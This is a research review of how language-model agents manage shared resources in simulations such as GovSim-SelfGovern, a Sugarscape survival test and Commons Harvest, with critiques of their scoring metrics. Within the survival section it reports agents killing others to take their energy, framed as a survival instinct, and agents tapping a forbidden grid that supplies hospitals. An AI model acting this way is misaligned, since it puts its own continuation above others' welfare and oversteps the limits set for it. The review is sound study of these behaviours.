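In the first two conditions, the benchmark's impatient agents apparently ask for everything, as Grok does, which would explain why Grok seemed to match them. Grok does not hold back in the third condition, where the benchmark's agents mostly do. Its groups look more like agents that covered each night's need without planning than like optimisers with a short horizon. GPT's and Gemini's gaps are smaller than the rule's in all three conditions, so those models showed some restraint. With fast regrowth, though, they showed much less than their fitted discount factors imply.

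The comparison is also limited because the benchmark's agents must always contribute, switch off and request the same fractions. The language models could react to the reserve, and Grok's agents evidently switched off far more once it was empty. After depletion, an agent loses half a unit for each missing kWh if it switches off, but a full unit if it relies on fallback, as a benchmark agent that never switches anything off must do. Depletion therefore hurts the benchmark's agents more than it hurt the models, which makes the calculation favour conservation. Constant policies also exclude rivals who take more when the reserve is fuller, which would weaken each agent's reason to hold back, and threats, which could strengthen it. Self-interested agents with flexible policies might drain the reserve even at γ = 0.95, in which case special impatience would not be needed to explain the models'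 behaviour.

The solution is also approximate. The search stops when it finds no policy change that would improve an agent's payoff by more than about 5 per cent, but this does not guarantee that none exists.

The benchmarks add up benefits over an infinite future, but the experiment ended after round 24. At γ = 0.95, about 29 per cent of the benchmarks' total weight falls after that round. The models were not told how long the run would last. A perfectly patient agent that expected a 10 per cent chance of the run ending after each round would have the same incentives as one with a discount factor of 0.90, so expecting the run to end soon can look just like impatience. Deliberate depletion at the end is a less likely explanation. A planner who knew the last round would stop conserving the resource only for the final eight or nine rounds, but at a demand of 1.2 the average reserve fell below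 its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7.

The benchmark also assumes that fallback is twice as bad as switching off demand. The prompt describes fallback as costly but does not specify this ratio. If an agent considered the two equally bad, its loss from each kWh of restraint would double relative to the loss from the fallback prevented, and a selfish agent would need to be more patient to conserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that other payoffs could change the comparison.

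Missing information may explain part of the depletion. Agents learn from the prompt that the reserve gains more energy when it has room and none when it is full, but not that regrowth also shrinks as the reserve empties. The reserve starts at half capacity, and any fall from there reduces regrowth, which is the opposite of what the wording implies. Agents saw the expected inflow for the current round but had no record of earlier ones, so they could not easily discover the pattern. Running the simulation with the full regrowth rule in the prompt would show how much of the gap this omission caused.

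At a demand of 1.2, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102. The incentives and the prompt were the same, so much of Gemini's original depletion seems to have come from too little reasoning about the consequences. GPT's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463, a difference that could be chance, and Grok's stayed at 0.58, the value that asking for everything would produce.

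## Simulations in which agents can starve or be expelled

In GovSim, agents that empty the lake lose their future income but cannot die. Some other simulations set a minimum that every agent must consume and remove any agent that consumes less. In these simulations, "survival" can mean that the resource lasts, that at least one agent survives or that the whole group does, and one of these can happen without another.

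In the simulations by Gupta and colleagues, a run ends as soon as one agent starves. In their rich environment, where the stock's growth rate is three times that in the scarce one, some groups of smaller models began with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and starved because they harvested too little. Groups that began with selfish norms often lasted longer. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for Sustainable Foraging Problem* (2024), a study of learning agents that forage from a shared supply, plots the number of living agents and the resource level separately, which distinguishes the death of agents from the depletion of the resource.

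### The rules of GovSim-SelfGovern

Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern (September 2026), keeps GovSim's five agents, 12 rounds and doubling fish stock, but each agent needs seven units of fish a round. If it catches less, its savings cover the difference. An agent whose savings run out starves and leaves the game for good. If the lake collapses, the run ends for everyone.

After each harvest, the agents talk and may propose laws, which they write as short Python programs. The simulation tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters a one-sentence summary and the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority then runs automatically every round. Laws can cap catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel members. In the comparison condition, the agents can talk but cannot make laws.

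The lake always starts full at 100 units, and the three versions of the game differ in how far its capacity then falls.

| Version | Final capacity | Sustainable harvest at that capacity | Needed by five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Tight | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal | 56 | 28 | 35 |

In the tight version, all five agents can survive if they save enough of the early surplus. Rehm designed the fatal version so that harvesting alone could not feed all five.

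If m is the number of completed rounds, T the horizon of 12, R the number of agents that starved and A the number left at the end, the two survival measures are

$$\text{ICS} = \mathbf{1}[m = T \text{ and } R = 0] \qquad \text{RS} = \mathbf{1}[m = T \text{ and } A \geq 1]$$

ICS stands for intact-community survival. R leaves out expelled agents, so a group that expels four members and feeds the fifth for 12 rounds counts as intact. Rehm notes that ICS means survival without uncontrolled starvation and does not require a complete group. RS is looser and requires only that at least one agent is left in round 12, however many starved.

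Three models show how the measures differ in the abundant version without laws. Each row averages five runs.

| Model | Rounds completed | Intact | At least one agent left | Agents still in the game when the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 12.0 | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 12.0 | 0% | 100% | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.6 | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |

Haiku's groups destroyed the lake before anyone starved. Mistral's groups never took more than the sustainable harvest, and most of their members starved even though the lake could have fed seven. Intact survival is zero for both, although Haiku's groups needed to fish less and Mistral's more. Mistral's groups would get a perfect score on GovSim's survival time.

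### What self-government changed

Rehm ran each of eight models five times in each condition, so each row covers 40 runs. A run that ended early counts as zero in the average number of survivors.

| Version | Laws | Intact | At least one agent left | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | no | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.1 |
| Abundant | yes | 75.0% | 85.0% | 4.0 |
| Tight | no | 5.0% | 20.0% | 0.5 |
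| Tight | yes | 5.0% | 22.5% | 0.6 |
| Fatal | no | 0% | 20.0% | 0.45 |
| Fatal | yes | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 |

When resources were abundant, 12 groups survived intact only if they could make laws, and three only if they could not (p = .035). Rehm made six such comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one looks significant by luck. After correction for this, the p-value is .211, so the benefit of making laws is plausible but not well established. The benefit also varied between models. With laws, Haiku's groups went from no intact runs to four out of five, almost half of the net gain of nine runs, while Mistral Small 4's fell from three to one.

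In the fatal version, only one group out of 40 survived intact. It had passed a law that took effect when the stock fell below 28 units, half of the lake's capacity. A stock that low can sustain a harvest of less than 14 units, enough for one agent, so the other four were expelled under the law. A full lake would have supported four agents, so the group lost three places by waiting until fish were scarce.

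### Two ways to reach 27.5 per cent

Rehm then ran three variants of the fatal version. In one, the groups used extended reasoning. In another, they started with 100 units in a shared treasury, and in the third, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. Overshoot is the share of rounds in which the group together took more than half of the lake's capacity.

| Fatal version with laws | Intact | At least one agent left | Average survivors | Overshoot |
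|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 | 58% |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.8 | 35% |
| Stocked treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.4 | 57% |
| One agent decides | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.5 | 49% |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 intact runs. All 11 groups with extended reasoning had shrunk, while ten of the 11 with a treasury kept all five agents. Across all runs that reached round 12, an average of 2.2 agents remained with extended reasoning and 4.3 with the treasury.

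The two changes also helped different models. Qwen 3.5 Flash survived intact in all five runs with the treasury but in none with extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 Nano survived intact in three runs with extended reasoning but in none with the treasury. The treasury adds food that the other groups did not have, so the better results with the treasury are not a sign of better judgement. The agents still had to pass laws to share out the food, and most groups did not do so in time.

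Groups that overshoot more often can still survive better. Qwen 3.5 Flash groups with a treasury overshot in 48% of rounds, yet all their agents survived. Mistral Small 4 groups with extended reasoning overshot in only 10% of rounds, but just one of the five groups had any agents left in round 12.

### Laws that the voters rejected

The agents often proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. In the standard condition, across all three versions, they passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of proposed laws whose preview named someone to be expelled. In the fatal version, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have expelled at least two agents at once, and one of those 91 passed.

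The votes also depended heavily on what the voters saw. Rehm took one law from a run and put altered versions of it to a vote. The share of votes in favour was 8% when the preview named an agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% when it named nobody because the expulsion would happen only if the stock fell further. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so most had noticed it.

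Replacing the vote with a single decision maker did not solve the problem. That agent enacted fewer laws per run than the voting groups did, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the vote. The timing of expulsions may also matter. In the fatal version, all seven groups that first expelled someone in the first three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. This difference may only reflect healthier groups acting earlier.

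### When no harvest can feed everyone

A low score in the fatal version is a failure only if the group could have done better. The final capacity of 56 is not enough to determine this, because agents can save surplus fish from the first rounds, when the lake is larger. Two groups without laws showed that saving works by keeping all five agents alive in the tight version, where taking exactly 35 units every round would have emptied the lake.

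According to the published rules, the capacity falls from 100 to 85, 70 and then 56. A group that knew this in advance could harvest 57.5, 50 and 42 units in the first three rounds, still let the lake refill each time, and save 44.5 units. By using those savings and running the lake down at the end, the group could feed everyone through round 11, but it would be 11 units short in round 12.

The published results suggest that the stock shrinks one round later than this. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took an average of exactly seven units each in the abundant version. Taking that much in the fatal version should empty the lake in round 6, but all of the model's runs there lasted seven rounds. A delay of one round would explain this and would give a total harvest of 224 units, close to the reported figure of about 227. With the delay, perfect planning could be just enough to keep all five agents alive.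 No group that voted on its laws kept all five alive without the treasury, but the fatal version may be fatal only to groups that do not save early.

One of Rehm's voting experiments describes a lake that really cannot feed five agents. Its capacity is 56 units from the start, and the agents have no savings. They can harvest at most 28 units in each of the first 11 rounds and 56 in the last, or 364 in total. Five agents need 420 units and four need 336. The invented histories below use that lake.

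| What happens | Agents left in round 12 | Intact | At least one agent left | Meals of seven units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group expels one agent before the first harvest | 4 | yes | yes | 48 |
| One agent gets no fish and starves in round 1 | 4 | no | yes | 48 |
| The group expels four agents before the first harvest | 1 | yes | yes | 12 |
| All five take seven units until the fish run out in round 3 | 0 | no | no | 12 at most |

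Expelling four agents gets the same two scores as expelling one, although three of those four could have stayed. It also provides no more meals than emptying the lake in three rounds. Counting survivors would distinguish these cases, especially if researchers divided the count by the most agents any plan could keep alive, which is four here. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do something similar for the energy reserve, using a social-planner calculation to check whether sustained use is possible before they judge depletion.

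The first two histories leave the same four agents alive, but only the first counts as intact. Whether that is reasonable depends on what happens to an expelled agent. The rules of the main game specify only that it is out of the game. In the voting experiment, Rehm added notes about its fate. Agents approved a peer's removal in 50% of votes without a note, in 51% with a note that the peer would find other work, and in 40% with a note that it would not survive. If expulsion means death, a group can turn a failure into a success under the intact measure by voting out an agent that would otherwise have starved, even though the agent dies either way.

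Willingness to leave also varied widely. With the fatal lake, agents approved their own removal in 91% of votes after a note about duty to the community, and in 2.5% after a note with instructions to put their own survival first. A few sentences in the prompt can therefore greatly change a group's score under scarcity.

### Deaths in other simulations

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that gather food on a grid. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and it dies when it has none left. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. Masumori and Ikegami track the population and report how often agents attack and share, but unlike Rehm, they have no pass-or-fail measure of group survival. Because agents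 reproduce, the population can hold steady while its original members die.

In the harshest test, two agents start with 20 units of energy each and no food is available. An agent that stays put lasts about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately kills the other and takes its energy. Either way, the two agents' lifespans total about 40 steps. Intact survival would be zero whatever they did, and a measure that required at least one survivor after 30 steps would favor killing. Attack and sharing rates are more informative here. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83%. In many trials, the agents searched for food together until both died.

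Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a survival instinct, but the evidence for a fixed drive is weak. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% when they added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. The sample may also be small. The percentages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that attacks fell from five to one.

All the agents can sometimes survive a shortage. In *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023), five GPT-4 players bid for water over 20 days, and each day's supply is less than their total need. A player loses one health point after one dry day and regains two when it next gets water, so players who drink every second day can stay alive. In the most generous setting, the supply averages half of the total need, which might be enough for everyone if the players took turns. The study counts survivors and also measures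 how intense the competition is by dividing the expected supply by the survivors' total need. This ratio rises when players die, even if the supply stays the same. For example, if the expected supply is 15 units and the players need 50, the ratio is 0.3, but it becomes 0.5 if players who need 20 of those 50 units die.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) describes a simulation in which four agents have enough power for all of them to survive. Each agent uses one unit a turn for 13 turns, and even in the scarcest setting all four survive if each draws 2.5 units from a shared battery. A death therefore shows that the group managed its power badly. Agents that avoided wrongdoing had a survival rate of only 50%, and agents almost never gave power to one another. But survival is an incomplete measure of conduct, because agents can also stay alive by tapping a forbidden grid that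 supplies hospitals and homes.

Cooperation can lower the number of agents that survive a whole simulation. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five language models use energy for every token they generate and gain it by answering questions, with no shared stock. A model that runs out shuts down until another donates energy to it. When the researchers told each model to maximise its own energy, the three smaller ones stayed active for all 30 rounds and the two larger ones always shut down. When they told the models to maximise the group's energy, the smaller ones gave energy to revive the larger ones, and some of the smaller ones then ran out themselves. The models' total active rounds rose slightly, from 109 to 112 out of a possible 150, but the average number of models that never shut down fell from 3 to 2.4.

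## Language models and human groups in Commons Harvest, with shocks and hidden rules

Rehm's groups had to manage a lake whose capacity shrank. Other researchers have tested groups in Commons Harvest, Melting Pot's apple game, by removing apples mid-game, adding a bot that constantly overharvests, or hiding some of the rules. Without such tests, it is hard to know whether a group would keep limiting its harvest after bad luck or in unfamiliar conditions.

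### Scoring the response to a shock

*Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative resilience as a group's ability to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in the face of events that threaten its joint welfare. It measures this by comparing games with and without a shock on four indicators: apples per agent, surviving trees per agent, equality of the harvest so far, and hunger, which depends on the time between meals. Each indicator must be defined so that a higher value means greater welfare.

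Let P(t) be an indicator's value in the disturbed game and R(t) its value in the undisturbed one. The shock comes at time tᵢ, the indicator reaches its lowest point at t_f, and the recovery period ends at t_r. The score for that indicator is

$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,(t_f - t_i) + G\,(t_r - t_f)}{t_r} \qquad F = \frac{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} P(t)\,dt}{\int_{t_i}^{t_f} R(t)\,dt}$$

G is the same ratio as F, but calculated over the recovery period, from t_f to t_r. If a shock changes nothing, the score is 1.

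Suppose an undisturbed orchard holds 60 apples throughout a 100-step game. In the disturbed game, a shock at step 20 makes the number of apples fall steadily from 60 to 20 by step 40, and it then climbs steadily to 50 by step 100. The orchard averages 40 apples during the decline and 35 during the recovery, so F is 40/60 and G is 35/60. The score is (20 + 13.3 + 35)/100, or 0.68.

Every step before the shock counts in full, so late shocks look mild. If a shock at step 90 destroyed all the apples at once and none grew back, the apple score would still be 0.9.

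*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) adopts this method but prints a different formula. Its F and G are integrals of P(t)/R(t), which already grow with the length of their periods, and the formula multiplies each by that length again. In an undisturbed game with the same timings, F would be 20 and G would be 60, so the score would be (20 + 20 × 20 + 60 × 60)/100, or 40.2. It would be 1 only if F and G were averages over time. The published scores are far from 40, so the calculations presumably used averages.

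When a game has several shocks, the 2024 method scores each one separately and combines them in order. For two shocks with scores J₁ and J₂, the result is

$$\frac{J_1 + J_2}{2}\,\bigl(1 + J_2 - J_1\bigr)$$

with limits at 0 and 1. The second factor rewards improvement. A group that scores 0.6 and then 0.8 gets 0.84, while a group that scores 0.8 and then 0.6 gets 0.56. But a group that scores 0.8 both times gets 0.8, less than the group that handled the first shock worse. In the 2024 experiments, one set of agents had higher resilience with three mild shocks than with two. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute this to the reward for improvement and see it as a sign of adaptation, but a poor response to an early shock increases the reward too.

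### When one indicator nears zero

The last step combines the four indicators with a harmonic mean, which is four divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The researchers chose it because it penalises low values more than an ordinary average does.

| Three indicators | Fourth indicator | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
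| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The harmonic mean of four indicators is at most four times the lowest one, so a group whose orchard dies scores low even if it divides the apples fairly. But when one indicator is near zero, the other three barely affect the score. If one is 0.01, raising the others from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the score only from 0.038 to 0.039.

Two of the four indicators, apples and trees, measure the state of the orchard and tend to fall together. If both drop to 0.2 while equality and hunger stay at 1, the combined score, which is the harmonic mean of the four, is 0.33. The score therefore mostly reflects the state of the orchard when apples and trees are scarce.

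### Choosing the undisturbed game

The 2024 experiments compared groups of agents trained by reinforcement learning with groups of agents that ran on GPT-4. When the shock removed apples, resilience generally fell with larger or more frequent shocks, and it fell more for the GPT-4 agents. When two overharvesting bots temporarily joined the game, the GPT-4 agents scored higher in all three tests. After the bots left, the number of apples in the GPT-4 games moved back towards its expected course, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these agents adapted.

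The comparison has another possible explanation, because each kind of agent was measured against its own undisturbed games. The GPT-4 agents tended to harvest rapidly, and bots can do less damage to an orchard that the group would have stripped anyway. In the extreme case, a group that always kills every tree by the same step would show no loss from a shock after that step. A high score means that a group did about as well as it does in undisturbed games, even if it does badly in those.

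To compare people with language models, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues therefore used the same reference value for all four conditions (people and GPT-4 agents, each with and without communication). For each condition, they averaged an indicator over five episodes and took the median over time. The reference value was the median of the four results.

This solves one problem, but it also makes a group's score depend on how the group harvests in ordinary conditions. Suppose the four conditions typically leave 40, 36, 16 and 12 apples on the trees, which gives a shared reference of 26. If a shock at step 20 of 100 has no effect on any group, the group with 40 apples still scores 1.43 and the group with 12 scores 0.57. The reference also depends on which conditions are in the study, so replacing one of the four could change the scores of the other three.

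### People and GPT-4 agents under the same shocks

The orchard in the December 2025 study had six trees and room for 64 apples, and each game lasted 250 steps. A bot that overharvested was present throughout. The researchers also added one, two or three shocks per game, removing each apple with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, which gave nine settings. The shocks always left at least one apple on a tree, so they could not kill a tree on their own.

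People steered their agents by keyboard and, like the artificial agents, saw only the area around them. The researchers told the players to collect as many apples as they could and explained the regrowth rule, including that a tree disappears when somebody takes its last apple. In the conditions with communication, people could send voice messages of up to ten seconds, and the GPT-4 agents could write up to 50 words at each step.

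Human groups had higher resilience scores than GPT-4 groups across the settings. The human scores stayed high as the shocks became more severe, and communication raised them only modestly. GPT-4 groups depended much more on communication, and their scores dropped sharply as conditions worsened if they couldn't talk. Those that could talk did well in several intermediate settings, but their scores still dropped in the most severe ones.

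People left more apples and more trees than the GPT-4 agents did, while equality and the time between meals were similar. The researchers suggest that people, unlike the GPT-4 agents, avoided taking the last apples on a tree. Equality fell slightly when groups could communicate, probably because they kept the bot away from the apples. If so, protecting the orchard from the bot lowered one of the four indicators of welfare.

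Because every group was compared with the same reference, the gap in resilience reflects both how much the shocks hurt each group and how much of the orchard the group would have used up without them. The GPT-4 groups tended to exhaust all the apples by the end of the game. But their scores also fell from milder to harsher settings, which a difference in ordinary harvesting cannot explain.

The order of play makes that second result harder to interpret. Every group played the nine settings in the same order, from mildest to harshest. After each game, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons. People's scores could have stayed steady because practice made up for the growing difficulty. The GPT-4 agents' decline could be due to the shocks, unhelpful lessons from earlier games, or both. Playing the settings in a random order would separate these effects.

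The messages contain little evidence that people did better because they negotiated agreements. People and GPT-4 agents used most of their messages to share information about the orchard, and seldom proposed joint strategies or made agreements. People also did well when they could not talk. When they could, they asked more questions than the GPT-4 agents, which more often announced their own plans.

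A harder series of games lasted 1,000 steps, with slower regrowth. Only people played it, because the GPT-4 groups had already emptied the orchard within 250 steps. Apples fell to about a quarter of capacity (16 of 64) and trees to about 60 per cent. With communication, resilience stayed above 0.79 in all nine settings. So people lost a good part of the orchard but kept the rest productive, despite the bot and a much longer game.

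The study's main text gives neither the number of people in each group nor the total number of participants, so it is difficult to judge how far the results would hold for other people. The only language model tested was GPT-4, from 2023, in one agent design. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the weakness may extend to other language-model agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory, but testing one model cannot establish that.

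The agent design may have contributed to the difficulty. It builds on *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024), in which three language-model agents played the same game with two overharvesting bots. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble interpreting a map made of symbols, so the researchers replaced it with sentences and coordinates. By default, the agent's planning and acting components received only the ten nearest observations. Mosquera and colleagues found that the agents were inclined to cooperate but did not show a clear understanding of how to do so effectively. An agent that cannot tell how many apples are left on a tree may take the last one unintentionally, a problem human players do not have when the tree is in view.

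### Resilience without much of a harvest

In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) later tried to train agents to be resilient. They recorded 500 games between two agents that moved at random, ranked the games by resilience, and worked out reward functions that would favour the higher-ranked games. They then trained new agents on these rewards, with or without an added point for each apple.

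Some of the resulting agents had high resilience because they hardly harvested. Unpicked apples raise the score for the state of the orchard, and the harmonic mean did not prevent this. The researchers therefore selected their final reward based on resilience, total harvest, how rarely agents ate the last apple, and how consistent the results were.

How often agents eat the last apple is a direct measure of collapse. With the selected reward, which combined the resilience term with the agents' own apples, they did so in 13.2 per cent of 500 games of up to 5,000 steps. The disruptions in those games were lost apples, slower regrowth and a period in which one agent moved at random.

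The researchers also tried the method on a larger map with four agents and three trees, where the shock came at step 300 of 2,000.

| Agents' training | Average resilience | Apple consumption | Average length (steps) | Games in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 0.889 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
| Own apples only | 0.814 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| None (random moves) | 0.274 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

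Agents rewarded only for their own apples destroyed the resource in half of their games, about four times as often as agents with the combined reward. The two groups showed statistically significant differences in harvest and game length, but not in resilience. Resilience varied widely between games, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5, which makes a small difference hard to detect. Measuring resilience against each group's undisturbed games could also hide a difference, because a group that does badly in those games has less to lose from a shock.

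The method also requires researchers to know when the shock began and to see the whole orchard. Both are easy in a simulation, but in a real setting researchers would have to detect the shock and estimate the state of the resource.

### Rules that agents must discover

*OpenSocialJax*, from October 2026, hides some of the game's conditions from the start, rather than changing them during play as a shock does. Its orchard game, OpenHarvest, has six patches of apples in up to five colours, and each apple passes through three visible stages, unripe, ripe and over-ripe, before it rots. An apple's colour and stage determine how many points it is worth and how fast its empty spot regrows. In one episode, a cyan apple was worth 1 point unripe, 0.25 ripe and 0.5 over-ripe. Each colour has six possible orders for the points and six for the regrowth speeds, so five colours allow 6¹⁰, or about 60 million,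 sets of rules. An agent therefore cannot simply recall the right strategy from its training data, as Gupta and colleagues worried agents could in GovSim.

Eight models played in teams, each made up of five copies of the same model. Each team played three episodes, each with its own map and hidden rules. An episode had five trials of up to 400 steps. The orchard grew back between trials, while the map and rules stayed the same and the agents kept their notes. The agents could not communicate, and each was told that only its own points counted.

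Every team used up the apples before the trial ended. The Claude Opus 5.5 agents still earned the most and had some of the most equal earnings. The last column of the table estimates how many apples an agent ate in a trial by dividing each model's return by its points per apple.

| Model | Return per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
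| GPT-6-Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 8.9 | 0.66 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.4 | 0.61 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 0.61 | 13.6 |

Opus's return was 63 per cent higher than Gemma's, but its agents ate only about 18 per cent more apples. Most of the difference came from eating apples at better times. Opus took 72 per cent of its apples at the stage that gave the highest reward for their colour, compared with 35 to 52 per cent for the other models. Return in this game therefore depends on learning the reward rules as well as on restraint, and someone who saw only the returns could overestimate how much restraint Opus showed. The two are connected, though, because an apple left to ripen also helps its neighbours regrow.

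Each model played three episodes, so small differences in this table mean little. The models also ran with different settings. For example, DeepSeek ran without extended reasoning because it tended to reason for too long, while most of the others used it.

### Why the orchards died

The instructions explained how regrowth depends on nearby apples and stated that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial, so the agents did not have to discover this themselves. Ignorance of the hidden rules is also unlikely to be the main cause of collapse. The agents learned more about the payoffs with each trial, but the orchards of the GPT and open-weight models did not last longer in later trials. By the fifth trial, GPT-6-Sol and DeepSeek knew as many of the payoffs as Opus did (76 to 78 per cent).

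Most teams stripped the orchard long before the final steps of a trial. Depletion in the final steps would not count against a team's cooperation, because the agents saw a step counter and knew that a fresh orchard would follow. In one GPT-6-Sol game, an agent at step 40 of the first trial had already seen one small patch bare and another reduced to a single apple. An Opus agent in the mixed team described below noted that its rivals stripped every patch by about steps 50 to 65. Mixed teams emptied the orchard about as fast as teams of the weaker models. Depletion that early wastes more than 300 steps of possible regrowth.

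Opus's teams kept the orchard productive for much longer. After the first trial, one agent wrote that a patch had died at step 64 because it and another agent had eaten all its apples, and resolved never to take the last three. The orchards lasted longest in the second trial, after which their lifetime shortened. From the third trial on, nearly all the Opus agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because others would take the apples anyway. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do".

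Those rivals were copies of the same model, which the instructions did not mention. Each agent expected the others to strip the patches and then did so itself, even though the group had managed better one trial earlier. This looks like a lack of trust rather than a lack of understanding, and the agents had no way to reassure one another. Repeating the test with only a chat added between trials could show whether communication would preserve the early restraint.

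To draw a Schelling diagram, the researchers told some GPT-6-Luna agents to care about the group and others to care only about their own score. The selfish agents earned more at every mix of the two types, so the game has both greed and fear, whereas the maps in Guo and colleagues' suite had shown only fear. An OpenHarvest agent thus has a reason to overharvest even if it trusts the others. The early depletion fits the usual meaning of a cooperation failure, but it is uncertain how many points the agents lost by it. The study's only reference is a script that eats apples as fast as possible, and nobody has calculated how many points a perfectly coordinated team could earn.

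### One careful agent among four others

*OpenSocialJax* also tested a mixed team, in which Opus 5.5 played with one agent each from Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6-Sol. Opus's return dropped to the level of the others, and the orchard disappeared far sooner than in the all-Opus teams. Some of the other models got slightly higher returns than they had when playing with their own copies. Opus still chose the stage with the highest return, but it stopped leaving apples to regrow, explaining in its notes that most of the apples it left went to others. One Opus agent zapped the worst overharvester once or twice but did not stop it.

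The lifetime of the mixed team's orchard does not show whether some of the five agents were more careless than others. At least one of them, Opus, harvested with more restraint when all its teammates were copies of itself. Opus behaved differently in the suite's other game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. It kept cleaning in the mixed team even when two of the others almost stopped. That team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus one, but Opus earned much less than it had among copies.

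One agent can keep a river clean whatever the others do, but it cannot protect an orchard alone, because the other four can eat any apple it spares. The number of overharvesters therefore matters when comparing these results with the human ones. The human groups kept most of their trees alive alongside one overharvesting bot, whereas Opus played with four other models whose own teams had all stripped the orchard early. *OpenSocialJax* does not include a test of four Opus agents with one overharvester, which would be a closer comparison.
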